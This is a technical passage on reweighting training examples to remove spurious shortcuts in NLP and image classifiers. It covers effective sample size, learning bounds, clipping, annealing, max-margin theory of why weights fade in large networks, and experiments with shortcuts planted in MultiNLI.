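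This freedom also lets the network set $g(x)$ near 0 everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. The training loss may be just as low, and Clark and colleagues saw this happen in some experiments. Xiong and colleagues also note that the learned-mixin loses the guarantee that the ideal main model is proportional to $P(k \mid x)/b_k$. To keep the network using the bias-only model, Clark and colleagues added a penalty that grows as $b_k^{\,g(x)}$, rescaled to sum to 1, becomes more uniform. The penalty's strength has to be tuned, but researchers can't use in-distribution data to find the value that best removes the shortcut. Clark and colleagues chose it using the test set, so their results for this variant are probably somewhat optimistic. The basic $1 - b$ rule has no such setting to tune.

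## What weighting costs in effective training size

Reweighting removes no examples, but an example with a weight close to zero has almost no influence on training. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) describes such examples as nearly discarded. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size. For $n$ examples with weights $w_1$ to $w_n$, it is

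$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

The idea goes back at least to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) cites that work when it explains the measure through the variance of a weighted average. Suppose the examples' losses are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$. Their weighted average then has variance $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the summed weights. An ordinary average of $m$ losses has variance $\sigma^2/m$, so the two variances are equal when $m = n_{\text{eff}}$.

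In the batch of four examples from the previous section, the weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The effective sample size is $1.2^2 / 0.84$, or about 1.7, so the weighted loss is about as precise as an ordinary average over fewer than two examples.

*Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) points out that multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change $n_{\text{eff}}$. It also proves that in large samples the effective share, $n_{\text{eff}}/n$, approaches $\mathbb{E}[w]^2/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, which is easy to calculate for a given shortcut. If the weights have mean 1 and variance $v$, the share is $1/(1+v)$. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) gives an equivalent formula. The proportional reduction in effective training size therefore depends only on how unequal the weights are.

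### The cost for two and three labels

Suppose there are two labels and the shortcut is right for a share $b$ of the examples. A calibrated bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of $b$ on aligned examples and $1-b$ on conflicting ones. Under the $1-b$ rule, aligned examples have a weight of $1-b$ and conflicting ones a weight of $b$. The average weight is $2b(1-b)$ and the average squared weight is $b(1-b)^2 + (1-b)b^2 = b(1-b)$, so the effective share is

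$$\frac{(2b(1-b))^2}{b(1-b)} = 4b(1-b)$$

Down-sampling can produce the same balance by keeping all the conflicting examples and an equal number of aligned ones. That leaves a fraction $2(1-b)$ of the original training set.

| Share of aligned examples | Effective share with weights | Share left by down-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 2% |

Weighting gives an effective sample size $2b$ times that of down-sampling because it uses all the aligned examples. In the balanced average, aligned and conflicting examples each get half the weight. Down-sampling makes the two halves equally noisy. Weighting averages the aligned half over many more examples, which removes most of its noise, but the conflicting half stays as noisy as before. The effective sample size therefore can't exceed four times the number of conflicting examples, however many aligned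 examples the developer collects.

MultiNLI has 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. If the two labels are entailment and non-entailment, weights that balance the two groups give these 2,419 examples an effective sample size of about 931. Down-sampling the larger group to match the smaller would leave 522 examples.

These figures are for a shortcut that is equally strong for every input. Suppose that $b$ is 0.95 for half of the inputs and the shortcut is uninformative for the other half. Weights of $1-b$ then have an effective share of 60%, but weights of $1/b$ have only 32%. This is because $1/b$ gives the inputs with a strong shortcut their original half of the total weight, and half of that has to come from a few conflicting examples. Weighting by $1-b$ reduces these inputs' share of the total, as does down-sampling, which would keep 55% of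 the data if the developer balanced each half separately. Weighting by $1/b$ can therefore be less precise than down-sampling, although the two estimate the loss for different mixtures of inputs.

With three labels and shortcut probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, weights of $1-b$ leave an effective training size of about 60% of the original, and full balancing with $1/b$ leaves about 42%. Deleting examples until the labels are equally common leaves 30%. The $1-b$ rule keeps a larger effective size partly because it balances the labels less, leaving 47% of the weight on the shortcut's label. Squaring the $1-b$ weights, as in the debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, reduces the effective size to 28% if the bias-only model is fixed and calibrated. For the SNLI hypotheses that contain "Nobody", of which 99.7% are contradictions, the effective size is about 1.2% with $1-b$ and 0.7% with $1/b$.

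### When few or no examples conflict with the shortcut

As $b$ approaches 1, the effective sample size approaches four times the number of conflicting examples. A dataset of 10,000 examples with only one conflicting example has an effective sample size of about 4.

No set of weights can balance data that has no conflicting examples. A perfectly calibrated bias-only model would give every correct label a probability of 1, so every $1-b$ weight would be zero and every $1/b$ weight would be 1. A real model might instead give every correct label a probability of 0.999. The $1-b$ weights would then be tiny but equal, and dividing them by their sum would result in ordinary training. Kish's formula would give an effective share of 100%, even though the weights would not have countered the shortcut. Clark and colleagues describe the need for at least a small number of bias-free examples as a general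 weakness of reweighting.

Small batches make the shortage worse. If 5% of the examples conflict with the shortcut, about a fifth of randomly drawn batches of 32 contain no conflicting example. In those batches, dividing by the sum of the weights undoes the down-weighting.

### Why down-weighting loses useful training data

Clark and colleagues raise a related concern about their ensemble methods, which include the product of experts. The main model learns little from examples that the bias-only model already predicts correctly, so the effective training set is smaller.

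Weighting shrinks the gradient from an aligned example, one that the shortcut labels correctly, even when the main model is getting it wrong. Some of the lost gradient would have reinforced the shortcut, but some would have helped the model learn the task. For example, a premise might describe dogs running and the hypothesis might describe them sleeping. A network could label this pair a contradiction from the word "sleeping" alone, but it could also learn from the pair that a dog can't run and sleep at the same time. Down-weighting the pair reduces how much the network learns of both the shortcut and this fact.

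Clark and colleagues say an ideal method would block the shortcut and still require the model to solve these examples by other means. They suspect this would take fine-grained control over how the model solves individual examples, which a single weight on the loss can't provide.

### Learning bounds

Learning theory also connects the spread of the weights to how well a model generalizes. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, study weights that are exactly equal to $q/p$, the ratio of the target distribution to the training distribution. In the simplest case, the loss lies between 0 and 1, no weight exceeds $M$, and the learner chooses from $N$ candidate classifiers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true loss $R$ of the chosen classifier on the target distribution satisfies

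$$R \le \hat R_w + \frac{2M\left(\log N + \log \frac{1}{\delta}\right)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\left(\log N + \log \frac{1}{\delta}\right)}{n}}$$

where $\hat R_w$ is its weighted loss on the $n$ training examples. These weights average 1, so $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is the effective sample size, and it takes the place of $n$ in the last term. With two labels and $b = 0.95$, that term is 2.3 times as large as it would be with equal weights.

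Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, so the dependence on the spread of the weights isn't just due to loose analysis. Under some conditions on the weights and the set of candidates, there is a fixed positive probability that at least one candidate's weighted loss is wrong by $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}[w^2]-1)/4n}$ or more.

The spread of the weights matters more than the largest weight. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves with slightly different centres. The ratio between them has no upper limit, but it is huge only for values that are very improbable under both curves, so $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is finite. Cortes and colleagues also prove a bound for such cases, but it converges more slowly. In their simulation, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ was finite when the training distribution was 0.75 times as wide as the target distribution, and learning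 succeeded fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times as wide, a few extreme points could dominate the weights, and the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training examples.

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, rewrite the bound for unlimited weights so that it is proportional to one over the square root of the effective share. They also prove that the share can't increase when the weights have to correct for additional features. By the same argument, when debiasing with $1/b$ weights, giving a calibrated bias-only model more features can only lower the effective sample size or leave it unchanged, so trying to cover every possible shortcut can reduce precision.

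These bounds are too loose for their numerical values to be useful for a large network, because such a network can represent so many different classifiers. They also assume the weights are known, but a debiasing method has to estimate them.

### What effective sample size leaves out

Effective sample size measures how precisely the weighted training loss estimates the loss on the target distribution, which is only loosely related to what a network can learn. A pretrained network such as BERT has learned a great deal about language before it is trained on the weighted data. Losing 80% of the effective sample probably harms it much less than it harms a network that must learn word meanings from the same examples.

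Large datasets are also redundant. MultiNLI has about 392,000 training pairs, so an effective share of 4% is still more than 15,000 pairs. Experiments that train on random subsets of SNLI, covered below under data filtering, test more directly how much the missing examples matter.

*Local case-control sampling* (2013) shows that the number of examples can be a poor measure of the information in them. The method uses a rough pilot model to choose a subset of the data for logistic regression, favouring examples whose labels the pilot predicts badly. If the regression model is correctly specified and the pilot is good enough, the final estimate has exactly twice the variance of one based on all the data, even though the subset may be very small, so most of the discarded examples would have added little. However, the method is designed to recover the model that the full dataset would give, which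 would include the shortcut.

In another respect, Kish's formula is too optimistic. It assumes that variation in the averaged quantity is unrelated to the weights, as the derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows. In debiasing, the two are usually related. Once a network has partly learned the shortcut, its losses on conflicting examples are probably larger and more variable than those on aligned examples. The most variable losses then have the largest weights, which makes the weighted average less precise than the formula implies.

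The formula also doesn't account for what the examples contain. In 133 of the conflicting MultiNLI examples, the model can use negation as a second shortcut. These examples are weaker evidence against using word overlap, but they add as much to the effective sample size as the other 128.

### Clipping and tempering the weights

Developers can recover some precision by making the weights more equal to each other, even though this moves them away from the ideal ratio. Cortes and colleagues bound the resulting error by the sum of two terms. One measures the bias from using the wrong weights, and the other grows with the spread of the weights used. In debiasing, this bias means that part of the correlation between the shortcut and the label returns.

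Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. Clipping is most tempting when a few weights are very large, like the 4,953 that Zhang and colleagues found in their Quora data. In a training set of 362,000 pairs with an average weight of 1, one weight that large would keep the effective sample size below 5,400.

Tempering raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. In Kimura and Hino's comparison, untempered importance weights work well on large enough samples but are unstable on small ones, so tempering can help most when conflicting examples are scarce.

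The table shows both remedies when the two labels are equally common and the shortcut is right 95% of the time. Full inverse weighting gives aligned examples a weight of 0.53 and conflicting examples a weight of 10.

| Weights | Weight on the shortcut's label | Effective share |
|---|---|---|
| Full inverse weights | 50% | 19% |
| Clipped at 5 | 67% | 37% |
| Square root of the inverse weights | 81% | 72% |
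| Equal weights | 95% | 100% |

In this simple case only the ratio between the two weights matters, so clipping and tempering offer the same trade-off. They differ when the strength of the shortcut varies. Tempering weakens the correction everywhere, while clipping leaves moderate weights unchanged and only partly corrects for the strongest shortcuts, which are often the ones the developer most wants to remove.

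Clipping doesn't always help. In the simulation by Cortes and colleagues, it made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made performance worse. They expect clipping to be less useful when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. Both kinds of large weight occur in debiasing. A conflicting example should have a large weight, but a small error in a probability near zero can also change that weight greatly.

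Cortes and colleagues had more success with a different compromise. They grouped weights of similar size, replaced each weight with its group's average and chose the number of groups by cross-validation. Training with these averages led to faster learning than training with the exact weights. Choosing the number of groups would be harder for a developer who is removing a shortcut, because ordinary validation data contains the shortcut too.

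### Annealing

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, change the weights during training instead. Their bias-only model is a copy of the main network trained on a small random sample, such as 2,000 MultiNLI examples for three passes. They chose settings that made this model 60% to 70% accurate on the remaining examples but more than 90% confident in most of its predictions. Because the model is so overconfident, the resulting example weights nearly remove the examples it classifies correctly. If it were 65% accurate and always gave its chosen label a probability of 0.95, the effective share would be about 42%, not much more than the 35% of examples it misclassifies.

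Utama and colleagues gradually restore weight to the other examples. They raise the bias-only probabilities to a power $\alpha$ and rescale them to sum to 1. $\alpha$ starts at 1 and falls steadily to a minimum, which they set at 0.8. An aligned example with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 starts with a weight of 0.02 and ends with about 0.05. A minimum of 0 would make all the weights equal by the end.

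The table gives their results for BERT, averaged over five runs. PAWS is a challenge set of sentence pairs that tests whether a model trained on the Quora questions relies on shared words. The Quora and PAWS figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant pairs that a model finds with the share of its picks that are relevant. The other figures are accuracies.

| Test | Ordinary training | Reweighting | With annealing |
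|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.5 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| HANS | 61.5 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.1 |
| FEVER Symmetric | 63.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| Quora, duplicates | 87.9 | 75.7 | 79.4 |
| Quora, non-duplicates | 92.9 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| PAWS, duplicates | 48.7 | 43.7 | 46.4 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 17.6 | 69.9 | 61.8 |

On MultiNLI, reweighting lowered in-distribution accuracy by 3.1 points, and annealing recovered 0.9 of them with no loss on HANS. On the Quora duplicates, annealing recovered 3.7 of the 12.2 points lost, but the score on the PAWS non-duplicates fell by 8.1. On FEVER, reweighting raised in-distribution accuracy despite down-weighting much of the data, so there was nothing to recover.

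Utama and colleagues attribute the in-distribution losses to the smaller effective training set. That is plausible, but a model that stops using the shortcut should lose some in-distribution accuracy even with unlimited data. Annealing restores both the training data and the shortcut, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the change in accuracy.

Their results for another method, confidence regularization, are ambiguous in the same way. It keeps every example at full weight but trains the main model on softened labels, which discourage confident predictions where the bias-only model is confident. With the same bias-only model and no annealing, it scored 83.9% on MultiNLI and 67.7% on HANS, keeping nearly all of the in-distribution accuracy and most of the improvement on HANS. But it scored 33.1 on the PAWS non-duplicates, less than half the score for reweighting.

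Utama and colleagues also tried lower minimums for $\alpha$ on the Quora data. The trade-off was still reasonable at 0.6, but at 0 the PAWS scores fell back to the level of ordinary training. The network had trained mostly with unequal weights, but it still learned the shortcut once the aligned examples regained full weight.

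## Theory of why weights can lose their effect in large networks

A weight changes how much an error on an example adds to the training loss. When a classifier can't avoid errors, the weights influence where it makes them. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights influence where. But a large network can often fit every training example almost perfectly. The weighted and unweighted losses are then both close to zero, so the weights may have no influence on the final classifier.

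### Experiments in which the weights fade

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small CIFAR-10 images of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes over the training data). Early in training, the networks favoured the class with more weight. By the end, the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs had no clear relationship to the weights.

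The networks also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label. Among networks with the same weights but different random starting points, 78% agreed. The first figure is slightly inflated because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote of nine networks, but the comparison suggests that the weights mattered no more than chance variation.

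For the weights to lose their effect, the network only needs to be able to fit its training set. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, so that no rule could separate the two classes perfectly, the network fitted the wrong labels too and the weights still had little effect.

Three common training techniques gave different results:

- **L2 regularization** adds a penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It restored part of the weights' effect.
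- **Batch normalization** rescales the signals inside a network using the statistics of each batch. Weights still affected a residual network with batch normalization after 1,000 epochs, but not the same network without it. Byrd and Lipton couldn't explain why.
- **Dropout** switches off randomly chosen units during training. It did not restore the effect.

Removing training examples had a lasting effect, unlike weighting them. Networks trained on fewer images of one class labelled more test images as the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't correct this.

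Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated much of this work with weight ratios from 128:1 to 1:128. The differently weighted networks converged by about epoch 230, and L2 regularization again restored some of the effect of weighting, while dropout did not. L2 regularization helped only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. With imbalances of up to 16:1, weighting failed to correct the predictions with or without L2 regularization. Weighting did help a small network on an imbalanced two-dimensional dataset, so it doesn't always fail. Vo also tested a shift in the mix of animals and vehicles, but every method stayed near 50% accuracy, so that test provides little evidence about weighting.

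### Why the maximum-margin solution ignores the weights

The usual explanation starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a parameter, adds the results and predicts the label from the sign of the total. The margin of an example is the size of this total, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. If some choice of parameters classifies every training example correctly, doubling them doubles every margin and lowers the cross-entropy loss. The loss therefore has no minimum at finite parameter values, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the parameters while their direction converges.

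That direction is the maximum-margin solution, the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a fixed overall size. Once an example has a large margin $m$, its loss is about $e^{-m}$, so the examples with the smallest margins dominate the total. Giving an example a weight $w$ changes its loss to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

Weighting an example by $w$ has the same effect as reducing its margin by $\log w$. A weight of 256 is equivalent to a reduction of only 5.5, which becomes negligible as the margins grow.

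*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler argument for the case of whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. The maximum-margin boundary depends on where the nearest points are, so extra copies of a point don't move it.

A case with two features shows how this happens. Let the first feature be genuine and the second a shortcut, with signs chosen so that positive values favour the correct label. Every aligned example is $(1, 2)$ and every conflicting example is $(2, -1)$. The classifier adds $a$ times the genuine feature to $b$ times the shortcut, and $a$ and $b$ start at zero. With the loss $e^{-m}$ and very small training steps, the margin after training time $t$ is exactly

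$$m_i(t) = \log(1 + 5 v_i t)$$

where $v_i$ is the share of the total weight on aligned or conflicting examples. (The two points are at right angles, so their margins grow independently, and 5 is the squared length of each.) The ratio $b/a$ measures how heavily the classifier relies on the shortcut. The table gives this ratio for a training set in which 5% of the examples are conflicting, so the first column of results is ordinary training.

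| Training time | 5% of weight on conflicting examples | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Limit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The weights make a large difference at first, but all three classifiers approach the same ratio. For any choice of positive weights, the limiting classifier still uses the shortcut a third as heavily as the genuine feature, so it would misclassify a new conflicting example at $(1, -4)$.

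Byrd and Lipton observed the same convergence on two-dimensional data with 512 points per class. Over 10,000 epochs, the decision boundaries of a logistic regression and a network with 64 hidden units both moved towards the maximum-margin line, regardless of the instance weights.

### What the weights do in finite training

The columns in the table converge very slowly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a general result of this kind for linear classifiers on separable data. After $t$ steps, the distance between the classifier's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

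$$\frac{\log n + D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $M$ limits the size of the weights, and $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin. The shares $p^*$ describe how much each example determines the maximum-margin boundary, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the weights are from those shares. The weights affect only the numerator, so their influence eventually disappears. This can take far longer than any real training run, because going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles $\log t$.

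According to this bound, training converges fastest when most of the weight is on the examples closest to the boundary. Faster convergence helps with debiasing only if the maximum-margin classifier is a good one, and in the two-feature case that classifier still depends on the shortcut.

Xu and colleagues also explain Byrd and Lipton's results for regularization. Early stopping and a strong penalty on the parameters prevent them from growing without limit, so the weights keep their influence. Dropout doesn't prevent this growth. If the data can't be separated, the weights also permanently affect the part of the solution that the inseparable examples determine.

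### Changing weights and stronger regularization

Varying the weights during training doesn't avoid the problem. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers every method that minimizes a weighted average of the losses, even if the weights change from step to step. These methods include group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which repeatedly raises the weight of the groups with the highest loss, and the annealed reweighting of Utama and colleagues.

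The proof is simplest for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Each training step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights change only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them, added to the starting parameters, fits every example exactly. Any weighting that reaches zero training error therefore gives the same solution. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all ended with the same parameters.

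The regression result extends to very wide neural networks, where L2 regularization preserves the weights' effect only if it is strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse. If the regularized network still gets its training loss below a small number $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of an unweighted, unregularized network by at most about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the digit experiment, a penalty strength of 0.1 made no lasting difference. A strength of 10 did, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

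These theorems assume unlimited training time and networks so wide that training barely changes their internal features. Ordinary networks can learn new features, so the theorems may not describe them well. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both limitations but point out that earlier comparisons on realistic tasks often found little benefit from reweighting methods, even with early stopping.

Product of experts probably has the same weakness. It adds $\log b_k$ to the main model's score for each label $k$, where $b_k$ is the bias-only model's probability for that label. With two labels, once the main model fits an example well, the loss is approximately the ordinary loss multiplied by $(1-b)/b$, where $b$ is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, so this factor acts as a weight on the example. Wang and colleagues similarly say that methods that add a fixed correction to the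 scores need regularization or early stopping to work.

### Why larger networks can rely more on the shortcut

The maximum-margin argument shows that weights stop mattering, but it doesn't explain why the resulting classifier relies on the shortcut. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) proposes an explanation based on memorization. An overparameterized network has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example.

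They used two image datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, and gender is the shortcut. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the shortcut. They weighted each example by the inverse of its group's share of the data, then varied the model's size.

On CelebA, the smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group, compared with more than 60% for networks large enough to reach zero training error. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model with zero training error did better than 42.4%. Average error fell as the networks grew on both datasets. Without weights, worst-group error was high at every size, so the weights helped the small models. The large models fitted the smallest groups perfectly in training but did worst on those groups in testing, which suggests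 that they had memorized the training examples.

To see why a network might rely on the shortcut, suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 training examples are aligned and that the genuine feature gives the wrong label for 16% of all the examples. A network that relies on the shortcut must memorize the 500 conflicting examples, while one that relies on the genuine feature must memorize about 1,600. Memorizing more examples takes larger parameters. The maximum-margin solution fits the data with the smallest parameters, so it favours the shortcut.

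Giving the 500 conflicting examples more weight doesn't change how many examples the model must memorize, whether it relies on the shortcut or the genuine feature. Subsampling, the down-sampling described earlier, reduces the number for the genuine feature. If the developer keeps only 500 aligned examples, relying on that feature requires memorizing only about 160 examples, while relying on the shortcut still requires memorizing 500.

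Sagawa and colleagues prove that weighting can fail in a linear model with many noise features, which the model can use to memorize examples. Even with weights, its worst-group error is at least two thirds, whereas a weighted model without the noise features can keep it below one quarter. The theorem requires the shortcut to match the label in at least 99.95% of examples, which is extreme, but simulations with 90% showed the same pattern. The best small model in those simulations had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for very large ones. Larger models did better when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, so size is harmful only when there is a shortcut.

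Subsampling also reversed the effect of network size in their experiments. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subsample containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best weighted network. The two networks had almost the same average error.

Weighting usually gives a larger effective sample size than down-sampling, but the extra precision matters only while reducing errors on some examples increases errors on others. Once the network can fit every example, the final classifier depends on which examples are in the training set.

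### Extreme examples and discarded data

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric reason for subsampling. With one feature and two separable classes, the maximum-margin boundary is halfway between the closest examples from opposite classes. The larger class usually contains more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller class.

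The largest of 100 random values from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. If one class has 10,000 examples and the other has 100, the boundary moves about 0.7 standard deviations towards the smaller class. Reducing both classes to 100 examples removes this shift on average. When the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the extreme examples can tilt the boundary so that it depends on the shortcut.

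The argument depends on how the features are distributed. If they are spread evenly over a fixed range, the examples in both classes reach almost to the edge of their range, so extra examples hardly move the boundary. Discarding data then gives no systematic benefit and can make the classifier worse.

Chaudhuri and colleagues compare subsampling with unweighted training, but their comparison also covers weighted training where the maximum-margin result applies, because weighting then does not change the final classifier. To see whether their theory fits real data, they plotted the main features that a network extracted from Waterbirds and CelebA. The groups had long tails, as the theory requires, rather than sharp edges. This evidence is indirect, and they suggest only that the effect may contribute to the success of subsampling.

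### Losses that preserve the effect of weights

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is the exponential shape of the loss, not the size of the network. They replace cross-entropy with a loss that falls like $1/m^\alpha$ for large margins, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A weight then changes the loss to

$$\frac{w}{m^\alpha} = \frac{1}{\left(m / w^{1/\alpha}\right)^\alpha}$$

The weight divides the margin by a constant factor instead of subtracting a fixed amount from it, so its effect doesn't disappear as the margins grow. For linear classifiers, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent approaches the direction that minimizes the weighted sum of $1/m^\alpha$ over the training examples.

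In the two-feature case with $\alpha = 1$, the three weightings now lead to different classifiers. The final value of $b/a$ is 0.93 with 5% of the weight on conflicting examples, 0.33 with 50% and −0.11 with 95%.

The margins in this case are proportional to the cube root of the weights. A similar relationship may explain a surprising result in the paper for a dataset with $\tau$ times as many examples of one class as of the other. The standard importance weight for the smaller class is $\tau$, but the proof uses about $\tau^3$. With that weight and $\alpha = 1$, the test error approaches zero as the dataset grows, while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at 1/8 or more. The proof assumes far more features than examples.

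Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. Their loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. The disadvantage is that the weights can be very large. With 19 examples of one class for each example of the other, $\tau^3$ is 6,859.

### How a network learns the shortcut first

A network can also come to depend on a shortcut without memorizing anything. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies inputs made of many values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining values are noise.

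The network in this analysis has one hidden layer and is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on small batches. Every batch contains new examples, so the network never has a fixed training set to memorize. Early in training, the shortcut's influence grows exponentially, at a rate roughly proportional to $\tfrac{1}{2} - \lambda$. The network soon classifies the aligned examples with large margins, so their gradients become small and little training signal remains for learning the XOR rule.

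LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a network's accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even with about as much data as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of input values grows. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, the shortcut's influence grew and then declined, and some hidden units learned XOR while others kept the shortcut.

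The proof covers unweighted training, but it suggests why weights can work if the developer applies them from the start. When every batch is new, weighting has the same average effect on the updates as changing the mix of examples. Weights that fully balance the data raise the effective value of $\lambda$ to one half, and the main term driving the shortcut's early growth becomes zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar similarly expect discarding aligned examples to slow the initial learning of the shortcut.

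Their analysis is also relevant to Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to the examples that a briefly trained network gets wrong. If training stops before that first network has learned the shortcut, its errors may not identify the examples that conflict with the shortcut.

### Fine-tuning for a few epochs

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model such as BERT for only 3 or 4 epochs, so training ends while the weights still have an effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the predictions of the most unevenly weighted models took more than 100 epochs to stabilise. The theory is therefore consistent with the results of Utama and colleagues, whose weights improved BERT's accuracy on HANS.

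The figure of 100 epochs isn't a safe limit for other projects, because Byrd and Lipton used plain SGD without a penalty on the parameters, and their paraphrase dataset has only a few thousand training pairs. The effect of the weights depends on how closely the network has fitted its training examples, especially the conflicting ones. If it gets nearly all the conflicting training examples right but does badly on new ones, it has probably memorized the training examples, and giving them more weight is unlikely to help.

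Pretraining may help in another way. In Zhai and colleagues' analysis, the final classifier depends on the training examples and the starting parameters even when it doesn't depend on the instance weights, so they suggest starting from a better pretrained model. If pretraining has already made the genuine feature easy to use, a network that relies on that feature should have to memorize fewer examples.

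The number of epochs and the strength of regularization therefore help determine how much the weights reduce bias. Byrd and Lipton ask whether there is a principled way to choose them. Choosing them with ordinary validation data may lead to longer training even as the weights lose their effect, because that data also contains the shortcut.

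## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the data

The theory doesn't settle how much reweighting helps in a training run of ordinary length. Researchers can measure this by planting a shortcut in an existing dataset, for example by adding to each hypothesis a word that usually matches the label. They then know how reliable the shortcut is and which examples conflict with it. They can also train a comparison model on the same data with the added word chosen at random. This model can't learn the shortcut, so its accuracy is a practical upper bound for the debiased models. Such a comparison is rarely possible with natural shortcuts, because nobody can remove them cleanly.

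### Three planted shortcuts in MultiNLI

Clark and colleagues added a "0", "1" or "2" to the start of every MultiNLI hypothesis, with each number standing for one label. They made three versions of the dataset:

- **Indicator:** The number matches the label in 80% of the training examples.
- **Excluder:** The number matches the label in only 3% of the examples. It nearly rules out one label but doesn't help to choose between the other two.
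- **Dependent:** A second number, at the end of the hypothesis, shows whether the first is reliable. In 80% of the examples the end number is 0, and the first number matches the label 90% of the time. In the other 20% the end number is 1, and the first number is random.

The bias-only model received only the first number. The main model was a recurrent network, an older design than BERT. The table gives its accuracy (%) when the planted numbers are random, with in-distribution accuracy in parentheses.

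| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 (86.5) | 68.1 (83.6) | 63.2 (87.9) |
| Reweighting by $1-b$ | 75.4 (82.7) | 70.4 (83.3) | 69.8 (85.5) |
| Product of experts | 76.3 (81.3) | 77.3 (80.4) | 71.9 (85.0) |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 (81.4) | 77.8 (78.9) | 75.8 (77.7) |
| Upper bound | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

On the Indicator data, the shortcut lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 9.6 points, and reweighting recovered 6.1 of them. The formula predicts an incomplete recovery, because $1-b$ weights leave the indicated label with 47% of the weight instead of a third. The gap between the two accuracies in each cell also measures reliance on the shortcut. It was 17.1 points with ordinary training, 7.3 with reweighting and 5.1 with the product of experts.

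### Why reweighting failed on the Excluder data

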